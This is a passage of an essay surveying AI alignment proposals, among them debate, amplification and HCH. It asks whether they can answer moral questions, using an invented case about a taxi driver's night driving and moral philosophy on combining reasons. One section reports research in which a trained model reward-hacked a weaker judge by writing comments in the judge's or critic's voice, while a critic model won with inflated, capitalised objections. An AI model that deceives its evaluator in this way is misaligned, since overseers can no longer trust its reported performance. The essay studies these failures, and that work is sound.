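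A single debate can stand in for the rest if the models are good at predicting which arguments will win. The model that argued for Alaska was rewarded for winning, so it should have chosen its best objection. If that objection failed, the others probably would have too. A model that is bad at predicting this may leave out an important objection, and you won't know it's missing. The larger hope is that the most convincing argument is also true and useful, which depends on how easily the judge can be misled.

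Irving and Askell's example is a normative question, and the debate includes claims about your preferences, such as "you prefer too hot to too cold", which you can check better than anyone. Their larger diagram of possible arguments also includes weighing judgements, such as the claim that the longer flight is insignificant compared with the length of the trip. You can settle that too, because it is your holiday and your standards apply. A judge deciding for other people can't rely on her own preferences in this way.

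Debate also differs from amplification in who answers the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues noted that amplification gives each sub-question to an independent copy of the model, which is trained just to answer it. In a debate, the answers come from models committed to a position on the main question, but the judge also hears an opponent's objections and doesn't have to think of the right sub-question herself.

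### What happened when researchers trained with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test of debate training with recent Google DeepMind models. One model learned to play two roles. As "Alice" it solved a competition mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it argued that her solution was wrong. A smaller model that had no further training read both and decided whether Alice's answer was correct. This judge ran eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

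For comparison, they trained the model as Alice alone, with the same judge. It soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In particular, it started writing comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't part of this version, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

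Debate largely prevented this. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The gain over training without Bob was small, but the researchers cared more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first answer matters after training. The developers discard Bob and the rest of the debate, much as amplification discards the tree. Bob may even lie, as long as his attacks improve Alice's first answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton wanted him to behave like a highly motivated defence attorney, but he also wrote in bold and capitals and announced catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Kenton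 and colleagues had to limit his critiques to 150 words, because without a limit he won almost every time by impressing the judge with their length.

In some runs the researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he stopped doing so because his reward depended on Alice losing. For Dana's question, a Bob trained the same way would have an incentive to find fault with even a reasonable recommendation. That might bring out a neglected factor, such as her night shifts, but it might also teach Alice to give whichever recommendation is easiest to defend.

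The researchers also asked Alice to write her solution in numbered steps of limited length, without Bob. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary single-player version and then fell quickly. They suspected that the format left the model with less capacity for the mathematics. Nobody supervised the individual steps, so the experiment isn't a fair test of supervising the process, but it suggests that a judge can still be fooled when the steps look easy to check.

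Kenton and colleagues describe less encouraging results from a concurrent study by Wells and others, who also trained models to debate mathematics in front of a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the difference may be partly due to the easier problems in that study. The starting model already solved most of them, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

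Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label answers correctly, which the judge would need to do to assign rewards in training. They did not train any models. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with five pairs of models. The critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues treat the idea that these differences explain when a critic helps as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairs.

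A judge can check an objection to a program by running the program on the input that supposedly makes it fail. She can check some objections to advice just as directly, such as the objection that the advice misreports a clinical trial. But she has no such test for the objection that the advice gives too little weight to permanent harm. It is also harder to say what it would mean for the critic to be better than the judge at recognising the right weight.

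None of these experiments, from the 2018 one on shuffles to the 2026 one on mathematics, trained a model on questions about what someone should do. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but they used mathematics because the answer key let them see when the judge was wrong. They warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

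For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful model that isn't part of the training to estimate whether the results are right. On a normative question, this would measure how much the trained model agrees with the more powerful one. They also expect language models to judge the debates during training, while people write the rules and audit the results. In Christiano's transit example, a person decided which risks were acceptable, but here the judge model would decide unless people had written rules for making that decision.

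## What would make the final answer right, and by whose standard?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest having a more powerful model estimate whether the trained model's results are right. For advice, this works only if the more powerful model applies the right standard, and it is hard to say what that standard is even when nobody disputes the facts.

Suppose Dana had the surgery and became one of the few patients with lasting glare. She asks whether she should keep driving her taxi at night. In this invented example, everyone agrees that night shifts earn her an extra $8,000 a year and that the glare raises her yearly chance of seriously injuring someone from 1 in 5,000 to 2 in 5,000.

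If the right answer is whatever Dana prefers now, she should keep driving at night, because she needs the money and has never had an accident. If it is what she would conclude after long and informed reflection, she might first talk to people injured by drivers and remember how harshly she judged a neighbour who drove home after three beers. She should then perhaps keep to well-lit main roads. If it is what a group would agree on, the cyclists, passengers and drivers of her city might settle on a yearly glare test and let anyone who passes drive anywhere. And if some things are right whatever anyone thinks, it may be wrong to double strangers' risk of injury for money, and then Dana should give up night driving even if neither she nor the city would ever believe it.

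A question tree can work towards any of these answers, but its users need to know which one.

Present preferences are the easiest to collect, but people's answers depend on how they are asked. Irving and Askell expect direct questions to bring out mostly quick intuitions, including biases. They think people may answer more accurately when asked which option they prefer in light of a particular argument. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target at all, and point out that some people are sociopaths and sadists.

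What a group agrees is right can differ from what its members usually do. Irving and Askell's example is a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee who decides how much to give back. In one community the correct thing may be to return at least half, and in another it may be something different. Researchers could find this out by asking people how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return.

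Irving and Askell leave open whether anything is good in an objective and universal sense, but they argue that developers can't yet use that sense of "good" as a training target either way. Someone who believes in an objective standard would still have to find out what it requires by thinking and arguing. She too would probably train a model on considered human judgements, but would treat them as evidence that could be wrong.

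### Reflective equilibrium

That leaves reflection as the standard most of this literature aims for. To reach reflective equilibrium, Dana has to make her principles and her judgements about cases fit together. She may start with the principle that a small risk to others is acceptable if the pay is good. She also thinks her neighbour should not have driven home after three beers, although the risk was small and a taxi would have cost him $40. She can't keep both views as they stand. She might decide she was too hard on him, or change her principle so that it also covers her own driving. The new principle will conflict with some other judgement, and she keeps revising until nothing conflicts.

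People won't necessarily reach the same views. If Dana gives up the judgement about her neighbour and her sister gives up the principle, each may reach a consistent set of views and still disagree with the other.

Irving and Askell use the term for something more ambitious. For them, the right answer is the one a person would give if she had been told about her biases in a way that helped her avoid them, had all the knowledge in the world, and could think for as long as she liked. They hope debate will approximate that answer.

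They doubt that the target is well defined for real people, and quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denied that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Moral judgements involve many parts of the brain, and reasoning is only one influence on them. So removing Dana's errors may not leave an ideal Dana.

Before her operation, Dana wondered whether to count permanent glare from surgery she didn't need as four times as bad as average. A researcher who regards this extra weight as ordinary loss aversion would correct it and recommend the surgery, while one who regards it as one of her values would recommend glasses. Telling researchers to remove biases doesn't help until someone has decided which of Dana's reactions are biases, and that is partly a normative question.

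### People consulting copies of themselves

Christiano (2012) tried to define considered judgement precisely enough for it to serve as an AI system's goal. *A formalization of indirect normativity* proposes a goal that refers to the outcome of a reflection instead of stating what is good. According to the blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the construction starts from a mathematical model of one human brain, in an environment where that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever measure of value the brain settles on. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

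In the later essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, he replaced the centuries with a few days and an oracle. A person gets a question Q and may spend several days on it, running experiments, writing programs or talking to friends. She can also put any other question to the oracle, which immediately tells her what she would have concluded about it by the same process. Christiano writes J for the function that supplies the oracle's answers, and R[J] for the function that gives her own answers when she can consult J. J is her considered judgement if

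J = R[J],

meaning that further reflection with J's help leaves J's answers as they were. He calls this reflective equilibrium too, though it requires only that her answers survive another round. A mathematical result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that at least one such function exists, provided that J may choose some of its answers at random.

The best-known version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in 2016) describes a man called Hugh whose question-answering machine perfectly imitates the answer he would give if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without limit. This is the idealised tree that the training loop tries to approximate. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

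One reader of the post asked how the process ever ends if every Hugh passes the question on. Another replied that Hugh can answer the questions he finds easy and split the others, keeping count of how often he and his copies have split them. If the original question is normative, he will eventually have to answer parts such as "How much should this risk count?" from intuition. His copies share his intuitions, so if he doesn't care about cyclists, a million Hughs won't correct him unless one of them finds an argument that persuades him. Christiano limited his hopes for HCH to people who are "suitably prudent and wise", so someone has to pick the person, and for night driving the cyclists and the taxi drivers would probably pick different people.

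Another difficulty is that J = R[J] can have several solutions. Suppose one copy is asked whether it is always wrong to endanger strangers for money. To test the principle, he asks another copy whether a courier who speeds is doing wrong. That copy tests the case against the principle, so he asks whether it is always wrong to endanger strangers for money. If each repeats the answer he gets, "yes" to both questions is a solution, and so is "no" to both. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique answer when questions depend on each other in circles, and suggested using only sets of questions that avoid this. He thought this was easy enough in chess, where a person only has to take care with drawn games because positions can repeat. Moral reflection is harder to arrange this way, because people use principles and cases to test each other.

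Some stable answers could be much worse. In Christiano's extreme example, every question is answered with a text that makes anyone who reads it give that same text as their own answer. He thought this was unlikely because people can answer some questions directly, and he hoped they could examine their own reasoning closely enough to catch milder forms. But he told a reader that ruling out bad solutions would take work and he wouldn't count on the method to find a good one by itself.

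In online forum posts about these proposals, Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev raised a different worry about defining values through an imagined person. Slepnev pointed out that the person may work out that she is probably in a simulation and start to behave differently. Dai added that she may then act in her own interest and neglect the real person whose values she is supposed to clarify. Christiano later sketched a version that avoids simulated centuries. It relies on predictions about people who live ordinary lives in the real world, protected by their AI, and say what they want to happen next. Ideally, none of them would have reason to think she was part of a thought experiment. He conceded that this doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. If such a person noticed that her AI had made a mistake years ago, she might keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different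 course in which she never existed. He thought it was unclear how to handle this.

### Would many short sessions add up to years of thought?

Christiano gave the person several days per question, while Ought gave its users 15 minutes. He recognised that too little time could ruin the method. A four-year-old with access to her own considered judgement would still say nothing sensible about political economy, and an adult with such access but only a few seconds per question might do no better. Christiano replied that adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can use the answer if they have a few days, which he expected to put them above a threshold that the child is below. He thought an adult with such access would probably play chess perfectly, while the child would still play terribly. Losing would show a chess player that she was below the threshold, but someone thinking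 about ethics has no comparable test. Christiano accepted that a wiser person might look back on us as we look back on the child.

The case for short sessions is clearest for a question such as where to buy a house. A person with years to spare could visit every neighbourhood in every city and check each for safety, price and things to do. Copies of her could instead divide the visits and report to a few other copies, who would compare the results. This would probably work well, because what she learns in one neighbourhood hardly changes how she should examine the next.

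It is less clear for questions that require people to learn something difficult along the way. A reader of Christiano's post asked what the hardest problem is that a tree with ten levels could solve, if each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who do about three million years of thinking in total. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, it could roughly get from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, though he said that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do all day.

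Moral views also change through experience. Dana might think differently about risk after a year of caring for someone injured by a driver. Defenders of idealised reflection reply that the idealised person can choose any experience she thinks would improve her views. That works for someone who has years, but a user with 15 minutes can only read someone else's account of such a year, which may be enough to inform her but not to change her mind.

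Years of reflection may also lead a person to a conclusion she should reject. Dai once described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter felt the opposite, because a grand theory of society can persuade someone that a whole class of people must die, even though her gut reaction is that killing so many people is wrong. Short sessions might be safer in this respect, because every copy of the person starts with her gut reactions intact, and one may recoil from the conclusion if someone shows her what it involves.

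People who discuss HCH differ on how literally to take the comparison with one person thinking for a very long time. Some hope, but don't claim to know, that HCH would do about as well. Others think safety requires only that a large team of non-experts can together be as capable as an expert, so the comparison needn't be literally true. That weaker claim would be enough for drafting a contract, where there are experts to compare with. It gives less support for using HCH to define what someone *should* do, because that use depends on the tree arriving at the person's own considered view. Nobody appears to have compared the tree's answer to a moral question with the person's own considered view.

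### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Even if everyone agreed to aim for considered judgement, developers would need to predict it without having people deliberate over every question. Christiano's oracle was a program that would answer 99% of the time by predicting what the person would say. The person would work out the answer in the other 1%, which would keep the program accurate. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans similarly aimed for an agent that takes whichever action people would rate highest after slow judgement. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares this kind of prediction to the early stages of distillation.

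Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether plentiful quick judgements could make up for a shortage of slow ones. In one task, volunteers answered estimation questions without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged statements by US politicians and journalists and could search the web. For the estimation questions, they entered a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60, and then had up to 180 more for a final judgement. For the political statements, these times were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 judgements on the estimation questions and 7,974 on the political statements.

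They then trained several algorithms to predict the final judgements. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual probability, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Political statements | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, with all the slow judgements in the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Same algorithm, with about 3% of them | 0.127 | 0.114 |
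| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

Removing nearly all the slow judgements made the algorithm's predictions only slightly worse, but on the political statements they were barely better than always predicting 50%, so there was little accuracy to lose. The algorithm only pooled everyone's answers to the same question, without using the question's wording or who was answering, so it had no basis for predicting answers to a question nobody had answered yet.

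Evans and colleagues reported serious problems with their data. People's final judgements were more accurate than their first ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Most volunteers answered so few questions that differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the questions' wording either. Later language models could surely learn more from the wording, but the data would still reflect eight minutes of thought rather than the days that Christiano had in mind.

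In the last row, predicting that people would give the true answer worked much worse than predicting 50% every time, mainly because people remained unsure. This matters for the choice of standard because a model that predicts considered judgement well will also reproduce the doubts and mistakes people still have after reflecting. Researchers can measure how far those judgements are from the truth on factual questions, but for Dana's night driving they would first have to agree on what the truth would be.

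Both tasks were factual, though Evans and colleagues noted that their method doesn't require this. They began a third task in which researchers rated how useful machine learning papers were to their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

### When people still disagree

Irving and Askell expect that people and cultures will disagree about what is good even at reflective equilibrium. An average of their views may represent none of them. Combining the views can also fail for formal reasons. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley reviews impossibility proofs from ethics that apply when people have several aims that can't be reduced to one another. He concludes that a highly capable AI system should not have a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks every outcome.

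Irving and Askell think a system can count as aligned without resolving such disagreements. It should recognise them and either choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or hand the question back for people to discuss further. They admit that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right at once. But for long-term safety, they believe doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. People can delay a decision that might be catastrophic while they gather more data, and meanwhile they are no worse off than they would be without a powerful AI system.

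Delay seems sensible for irreversible decisions. When Dana was unsure about the surgery, waiting a year did her little harm, and she could still have had it later. But waiting also has consequences, and these often favour one side. If the city changes nothing until everyone agrees about glare, Dana stays on the road at night and the cyclists carry the extra risk for as long as the taxi drivers hold out. If she has to stay at home while the city discusses it, she loses $8,000 a year because of people who may turn out to be wrong. An adviser that declines to answer leaves the existing rule in force, and people also disagree about whether that rule should apply during the delay.

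The comparison with having no powerful AI system also assumes that nobody else has one. If one developer's system waits for people to finish deliberating and another's goes ahead, the outcome depends on the second system. So waiting is safe only if other systems also wait, or if what they do in the meantime can be undone.

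## Can a moral judgement be assembled from separately answered parts?

Whichever standard a question tree works towards, someone has to turn the sub-answers into a verdict. In the eye-surgery example, the last user did this by subtracting costs from benefits. This gives the right result only if none of the figures depends on the others and subtraction is the right way to combine them.

The general assumption is that

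V = f(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

V is the verdict, each *a* is a sub-answer that someone can settle without knowing the others, and *f* is the rule that combines them. In the strong form of the assumption, *f* is a weighted sum, so a user multiplies each sub-answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as in Dana's calculation. In the weak form, *f* can be any rule. For example, Dana might have the surgery if it comes out ahead on cost and her surgeon finds no medical objection. This rule isn't a weighted sum, because no saving can make up for a medical objection, but different people can still answer the two parts.

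The weak form can seem trivially true. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, points out that a single function can describe even considerations that combine differently in different situations. His example is a function that adds two numbers if both are even and otherwise multiplies them. A table listing the right verdict for every possible situation would also be a function, but nobody could write it. So for a question tree, the weak form has to mean that people can settle the sub-answers separately, and that someone can then either state the rule for combining them or apply it by judgement.

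### When the parts don't add up

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, G. E. Moore (1903) warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. Suppose a city asks whether to move a painting from a vault to a gallery. One user considers how valuable the painting is if nobody ever sees it, and rates it 1. Another considers how valuable it is for a visitor to be aware of something, whatever it is, and also answers 1, since that includes being aware of a blank wall. The two answers add up to 2, but seeing the painting may be worth 50.

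This counts against the strong form. The weak form survives, because Moore also held that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. Both users have therefore answered correctly, and a third user can ask how valuable it is for a visitor to see this painting. The rule then adds something for the combination.

In *The additive fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan criticised the common practice of testing whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. The best-known example comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by until he is dead. Rachels thought neither man behaves worse than the other, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan replied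 that this inference assumes an act's moral status is a sum of separate contributions.

Some invented numbers show why the assumption matters. Suppose malice has a badness of 10, killing 6 and letting die 2. If these are added, the first man scores 16 and the second 12, and killing is worse by 4 in every pair of cases. Someone who sees no difference between the two men would then have to conclude that killing and letting die contribute equally everywhere. But if an act is only as bad as its worst feature, both men score 10, while a doctor who kills a patient out of kindness scores 6 and one who lets a patient die out of kindness scores 2. The "worst feature" rule may well be wrong too, but under it we can't infer anything about the doctors from the drowning cases.

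Kagan's objection also damages only the strong form. Three users could supply the three numbers, and taking the largest is as easy as adding them. But the objection does count against Ought's idea of having software reuse recorded steps. If a user comparing the two drownings answers that killing and letting die are equally bad, the software shouldn't reuse that answer for a hospital case.

### Restoring the sum by choosing other parts

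A defender of sums can reply that these examples divide the whole in the wrong places. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better if a virtuous person is happy but worse if a vicious person is. The values in this table are invented to fit that view.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | −5 | 0 |

Happiness adds 6 in the first row and subtracts 5 in the second, so no single value for happiness fits both. Brown answers that "this person is virtuous" and "this person is happy" overlap. Each implies that the person is virtuous or happy, so adding their values counts this shared part twice.

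He shows that parts which don't overlap can always give the right totals, with at most slight restrictions. Here there are four such parts, each ruling out one box of the table. Ruling out "virtuous and happy" must have the value −7, "virtuous and unhappy" −1, "vicious and happy" 8, and "vicious and unhappy" 3. A happy, virtuous person is in none of the last three boxes, so the total is −1 + 8 + 3 = 10. The totals for the other boxes are also correct.

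This makes the sum work but doesn't help with a question tree. Nobody could answer "8" to "How good is it that this person is not both vicious and happy?" without first filling in the table and working backwards. Brown concludes that additivity matters only where parts can exist independently, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. A question tree needs parts that people can judge independently, even if those parts can't exist independently.

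In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz also defends adding up values, starting from what someone wants for its own sake, such as freedom from pain. Users could follow him by leaving out everything Dana wants only as a means to something else. They would still have to find out whether the remaining things affect each other's value.

### When a consideration changes sides

Jonathan Dancy questions whether a consideration has any fixed value to contribute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the pleasure someone would get from an act usually counts in favour of it, but if the pleasure comes from torturing a cat, it arguably makes the act worse.

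In another standard example, Maya borrows a book from Leo and then learns that he stole it. One user considers how strongly borrowing something counts in favour of returning it to the lender, and answers 5. Another considers how strongly the theft counts against returning the book to Leo, and answers 8. The total is −3, so Maya shouldn't give it back to him. But if she also promised to return it, and a third user gives the promise another 5, the total becomes 2 and she should. A holist would say that the theft stops the borrowing and the promise from counting at all, rather than outweighing them, however many promises Maya made.

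This also undermines the weak form if the sub-answers are weights, because nobody can say how much the borrowing counts without knowing about the theft. Dancy compares this kind of isolation to working out what one footballer contributed to today's win by imagining that nobody else was on the pitch. Factual leaves are safer because one user can find out whether Maya borrowed the book, another can find out whether Leo stole it, and a user higher up can apply the rule that people should return what they borrow unless the lender stole it.

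People may not be able to write down enough of these rules. Particularists such as Dancy deny that moral judgement depends on having them. On Berker's reading, they also think that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. If that is right, users could apply *f* only by judging each case, and a checker would have no rule to check their judgements against.

Holism alone doesn't establish this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make it, but only if the audience will appreciate it. The humour counts for more if the mood is unduly sombre, and may not count at all if the remark is also offensive. These interactions could still follow rules. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that they must, because some people judge reliably in new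 situations, and this is possible only if a finite number of considerations affect each other in regular ways. Others reply that people learn plenty of things without principles.

Berker attacks particularism with an analogy from physics. In Newton's theory, how strongly one body pulls another depends only on those two bodies, and the total force is the sum of the separate pulls. If each pull instead depended on every other body present, and no formula described how the pulls combine, it would be hard to say what "this body pulls that one" meant. Berker thinks particularists have the same trouble explaining what they mean by a reason. He doesn't claim to have found any moral rules, and suggests that particularists might do better to stop talking about separate reasons. If they are right to stop, a question tree shouldn't start with a list of weighted factors.

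### Three judges and two premises

A group's verdict may not follow from its two sub-answers by a simple rule, even if each member's verdict does. Suppose three judges consider whether Dana should give up night driving. They agree that she should if the extra risk to strangers is serious and $8,000 a year is a reasonable sacrifice to ask of her. Otherwise, she may continue.

| | Is the risk serious? | Is the sacrifice reasonable? | Should she stop? |
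|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern, now known as the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. One majority may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that let each person hold any consistent set of views, count everyone equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question. No such method can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these.

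In a question tree, the result depends on who answers which question. If two different judges, picked at random, answer the two premises, three of the six possible assignments lead to the answer that Dana should stop. A single judge picked at random would reach that answer only one time in three. In one of the six assignments, B assesses the risk and C assesses the sacrifice. Both say yes, so the tree's answer is that Dana should stop, even though neither B nor C thinks she should and a checker could find no mistake by anyone.

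Having all three judges vote on each premise makes things worse, because the answer is then always that she should stop. If they vote on the verdict instead, Dana may keep driving, but no reason for it has majority support, because B objects to the sacrifice and C doubts the risk. Dana might prefer a vote on the premises because it gives her reasons she can examine, but B and C might reasonably complain that it gives a result most of the judges reject.

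The dilemma can't arise if everyone in the tree would give the same answers, as Ought's interchangeable users or Christiano's copies of one person would. It can arise when people with different values fill the workspaces, and perhaps also when a language model answers the same question differently across runs.

### Revising principles and cases together

In a simple tree, users settle the sub-answers first and the verdict last. Someone aiming for reflective equilibrium also uses verdicts to correct the sub-answers. Dana's principle about small risks, for example, clashed with her view of the neighbour who drove home after three beers. Suppose a user asked for a better principle proposes that nobody may add to strangers' risk in order to earn or save money. By that principle, the neighbour was wrong to drive, having saved $40 by not taking a taxi. Another user applies it to Dana and concludes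 that she should stop driving at night.

But the same principle would also require every taxi driver with perfect eyesight to stop, because all driving adds some risk. Most people would take that as evidence against the principle. The user who proposed it won't find out, because her part ended when she sent in her answer. A better principle might forbid driving while impaired. Someone would then have to ask whether glare is like alcohol in the relevant way. Nobody could have put that question in the original tree, because it arises only from the revised principle.

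So the sub-answers and the verdict depend on each other. As with the circular questions in Christiano's scheme, there can be more than one stable solution. Users who treat the neighbour's guilt as settled will probably end up with a strict principle, while those who start from the view that ordinary taxi driving is fine may end up excusing him.

Ought plans to keep workspaces open so that when a sub-answer changes, users redo the answers that depend on it. This would help, but for moral questions, a user who finds a verdict unacceptable would also need to be able to reopen the principle behind it. The organisers could run the tree in rounds and, after each round, ask someone whether the current principle fits a handful of short cases. A person can probably answer that in 15 minutes.

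Deciding when to stop would be harder. A user who rejects a verdict may have found a flaw in the principle, or may just dislike the verdict. Dana could gain or lose $8,000 a year depending on the answer, so she has a motive to keep reopening the principle until it gives the answer she wants. A fixed number of rounds would prevent this, but could end the process just before someone thought of a decisive case.

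### Asking about connections and passing context down

Users can deal with some of the other objections by asking directly how the factors interact. Ten factors form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, but nobody needs to go through them all, because most will be uninteresting. Instead, one user could read a list of the ten factors and say whether any of them changes how much another counts. She would easily spot that the theft of a book affects the duty to return it, but she would miss a connection that doesn't show in a one-line description, such as an old laser that makes Dana's clinic both cheap and risky.

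A sub-question can also include more context. "How strongly does a promise count?" might become "How strongly does a promise count if someone made it under threat?" Dancy considers a similar proposal for rescuing general principles. Someone starts by saying that a promise is a reason to do what one promised, then adds the conditions that the promised act is not immoral and that nobody extracted the promise by force. Dancy sees no obvious point at which the list of conditions has to end. He also objects that the expanded statement is no longer itself a reason and only guarantees that it contains one. For example, a person's reason for keeping a promise may be that she made it, but would hardly be that nobody threatened her.

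The second complaint matters less for a question tree, because its users want the right verdict and don't need a perfect account of which part of the question supplies the reason. The lack of a stopping point matters a great deal, because each added condition takes time to read, and a sub-question that includes all the context is as hard as the original. If McKeever and Ridge are right that the relevant conditions are finite and regular, users could build up checklists over time, for instance of what can cancel a promise, but even a finite checklist may be too long to work through in 15 minutes.

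A more modest arrangement would split up the fact-finding and leave the weighing to one person who sees short answers to everything. That person can notice that the lender was a thief. But the weighing, which is the hardest part to check, then happens in a single step.

### What research on separate ratings supports

The objections so far come from philosophy and logic, but psychologists have found that people often judge better when they rate the parts separately, even if the ratings are then simply added up. Robyn Dawes reviewed much of this evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one set of data, people predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Adding up the same ten pieces with equal weights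 gave a correlation of 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them in their heads.

So a sum can be the wrong rule in principle and still do better than a person, who may weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next. This counts in favour of the strong form. But Dawes also explained that sums work well when each factor points in the same direction whatever the others are. Better test scores, for example, predict better grades for diligent and lazy students alike. The holists' examples are cases where this condition fails. More pleasure doesn't make torturing a cat any better, and more promises don't strengthen the case for giving a thief his loot. His evidence is therefore of little help with the moral questions on which holists and their opponents disagree.

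Dawes could also use the grades to check which predictions were better. Dana's question about night driving has no such measure. Researchers could test whether people who rate the risk and the sacrifice separately agree more with each other, or with their own answers from a month earlier. This consistency matters because a verdict that changes from day to day is a bad one to train a model on. But agreement wouldn't show that the verdict is right, since people could agree because they all forgot about the cyclists.

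Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a method for business decisions, such as whether to buy another company, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). The decision makers list the key factors in advance, assess each one on its own evidence, and put off forming an overall opinion until all the assessments are in. They then consider the assessments together and use their judgement, including intuition, so they can notice when one factor cancels another. The method therefore needs only the weak form. It draws on research on job interviews, where interviewers who rate a few traits one at a time predict performance better than those who go by a general impression. But that research again relies on a measurable outcome, here job performance.

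Dawes also described a case much closer to a normative question. In the 1970s, the police in Denver wanted a new type of bullet, and many citizens objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman reported how researchers helped settle the dispute. The researchers asked politicians and members of the public how much they cared about stopping a suspect, the severity of injuries and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on those three points. When the researchers combined the two sets of answers, they found a bullet that was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them seriously. The city council accepted it.

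This is probably the best evidence that splitting a question can help people who disagree about values, because it stopped them from arguing about bullets when their disagreement was about priorities. It was also a lucky case, since the new bullet was better than the old one in the respects the two sides cared about, so neither had to compromise. Dana, however, can't earn the extra money from night shifts without putting other people at greater risk.

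## Do people and language models answer better when each sees only a part of the question?

The ballistics experts in Denver could rate bullets without thinking about anything else because they had spent years studying them. A user in a question tree has 15 minutes and may know nothing about her part of the question. Ought gives the example "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" Someone new to this branch of physics can look up each term, but the explanations will contain more terms she doesn't know, and she will run out of time long before she can give a good answer. Splitting the question doesn't obviously help, because the next user knows no more physics than she does.

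### Concepts that take weeks to learn

The exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook raises the same problem. The earlier exercises teach a reader rules of thumb that she may never have put into words, so users who haven't done them need a written substitute. In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller wasn't sure what that substitute would look like, but he suggested starting with a detailed record of what the statements in the exercise mean, linked by pointers, so that users could ask whether one statement implies another.

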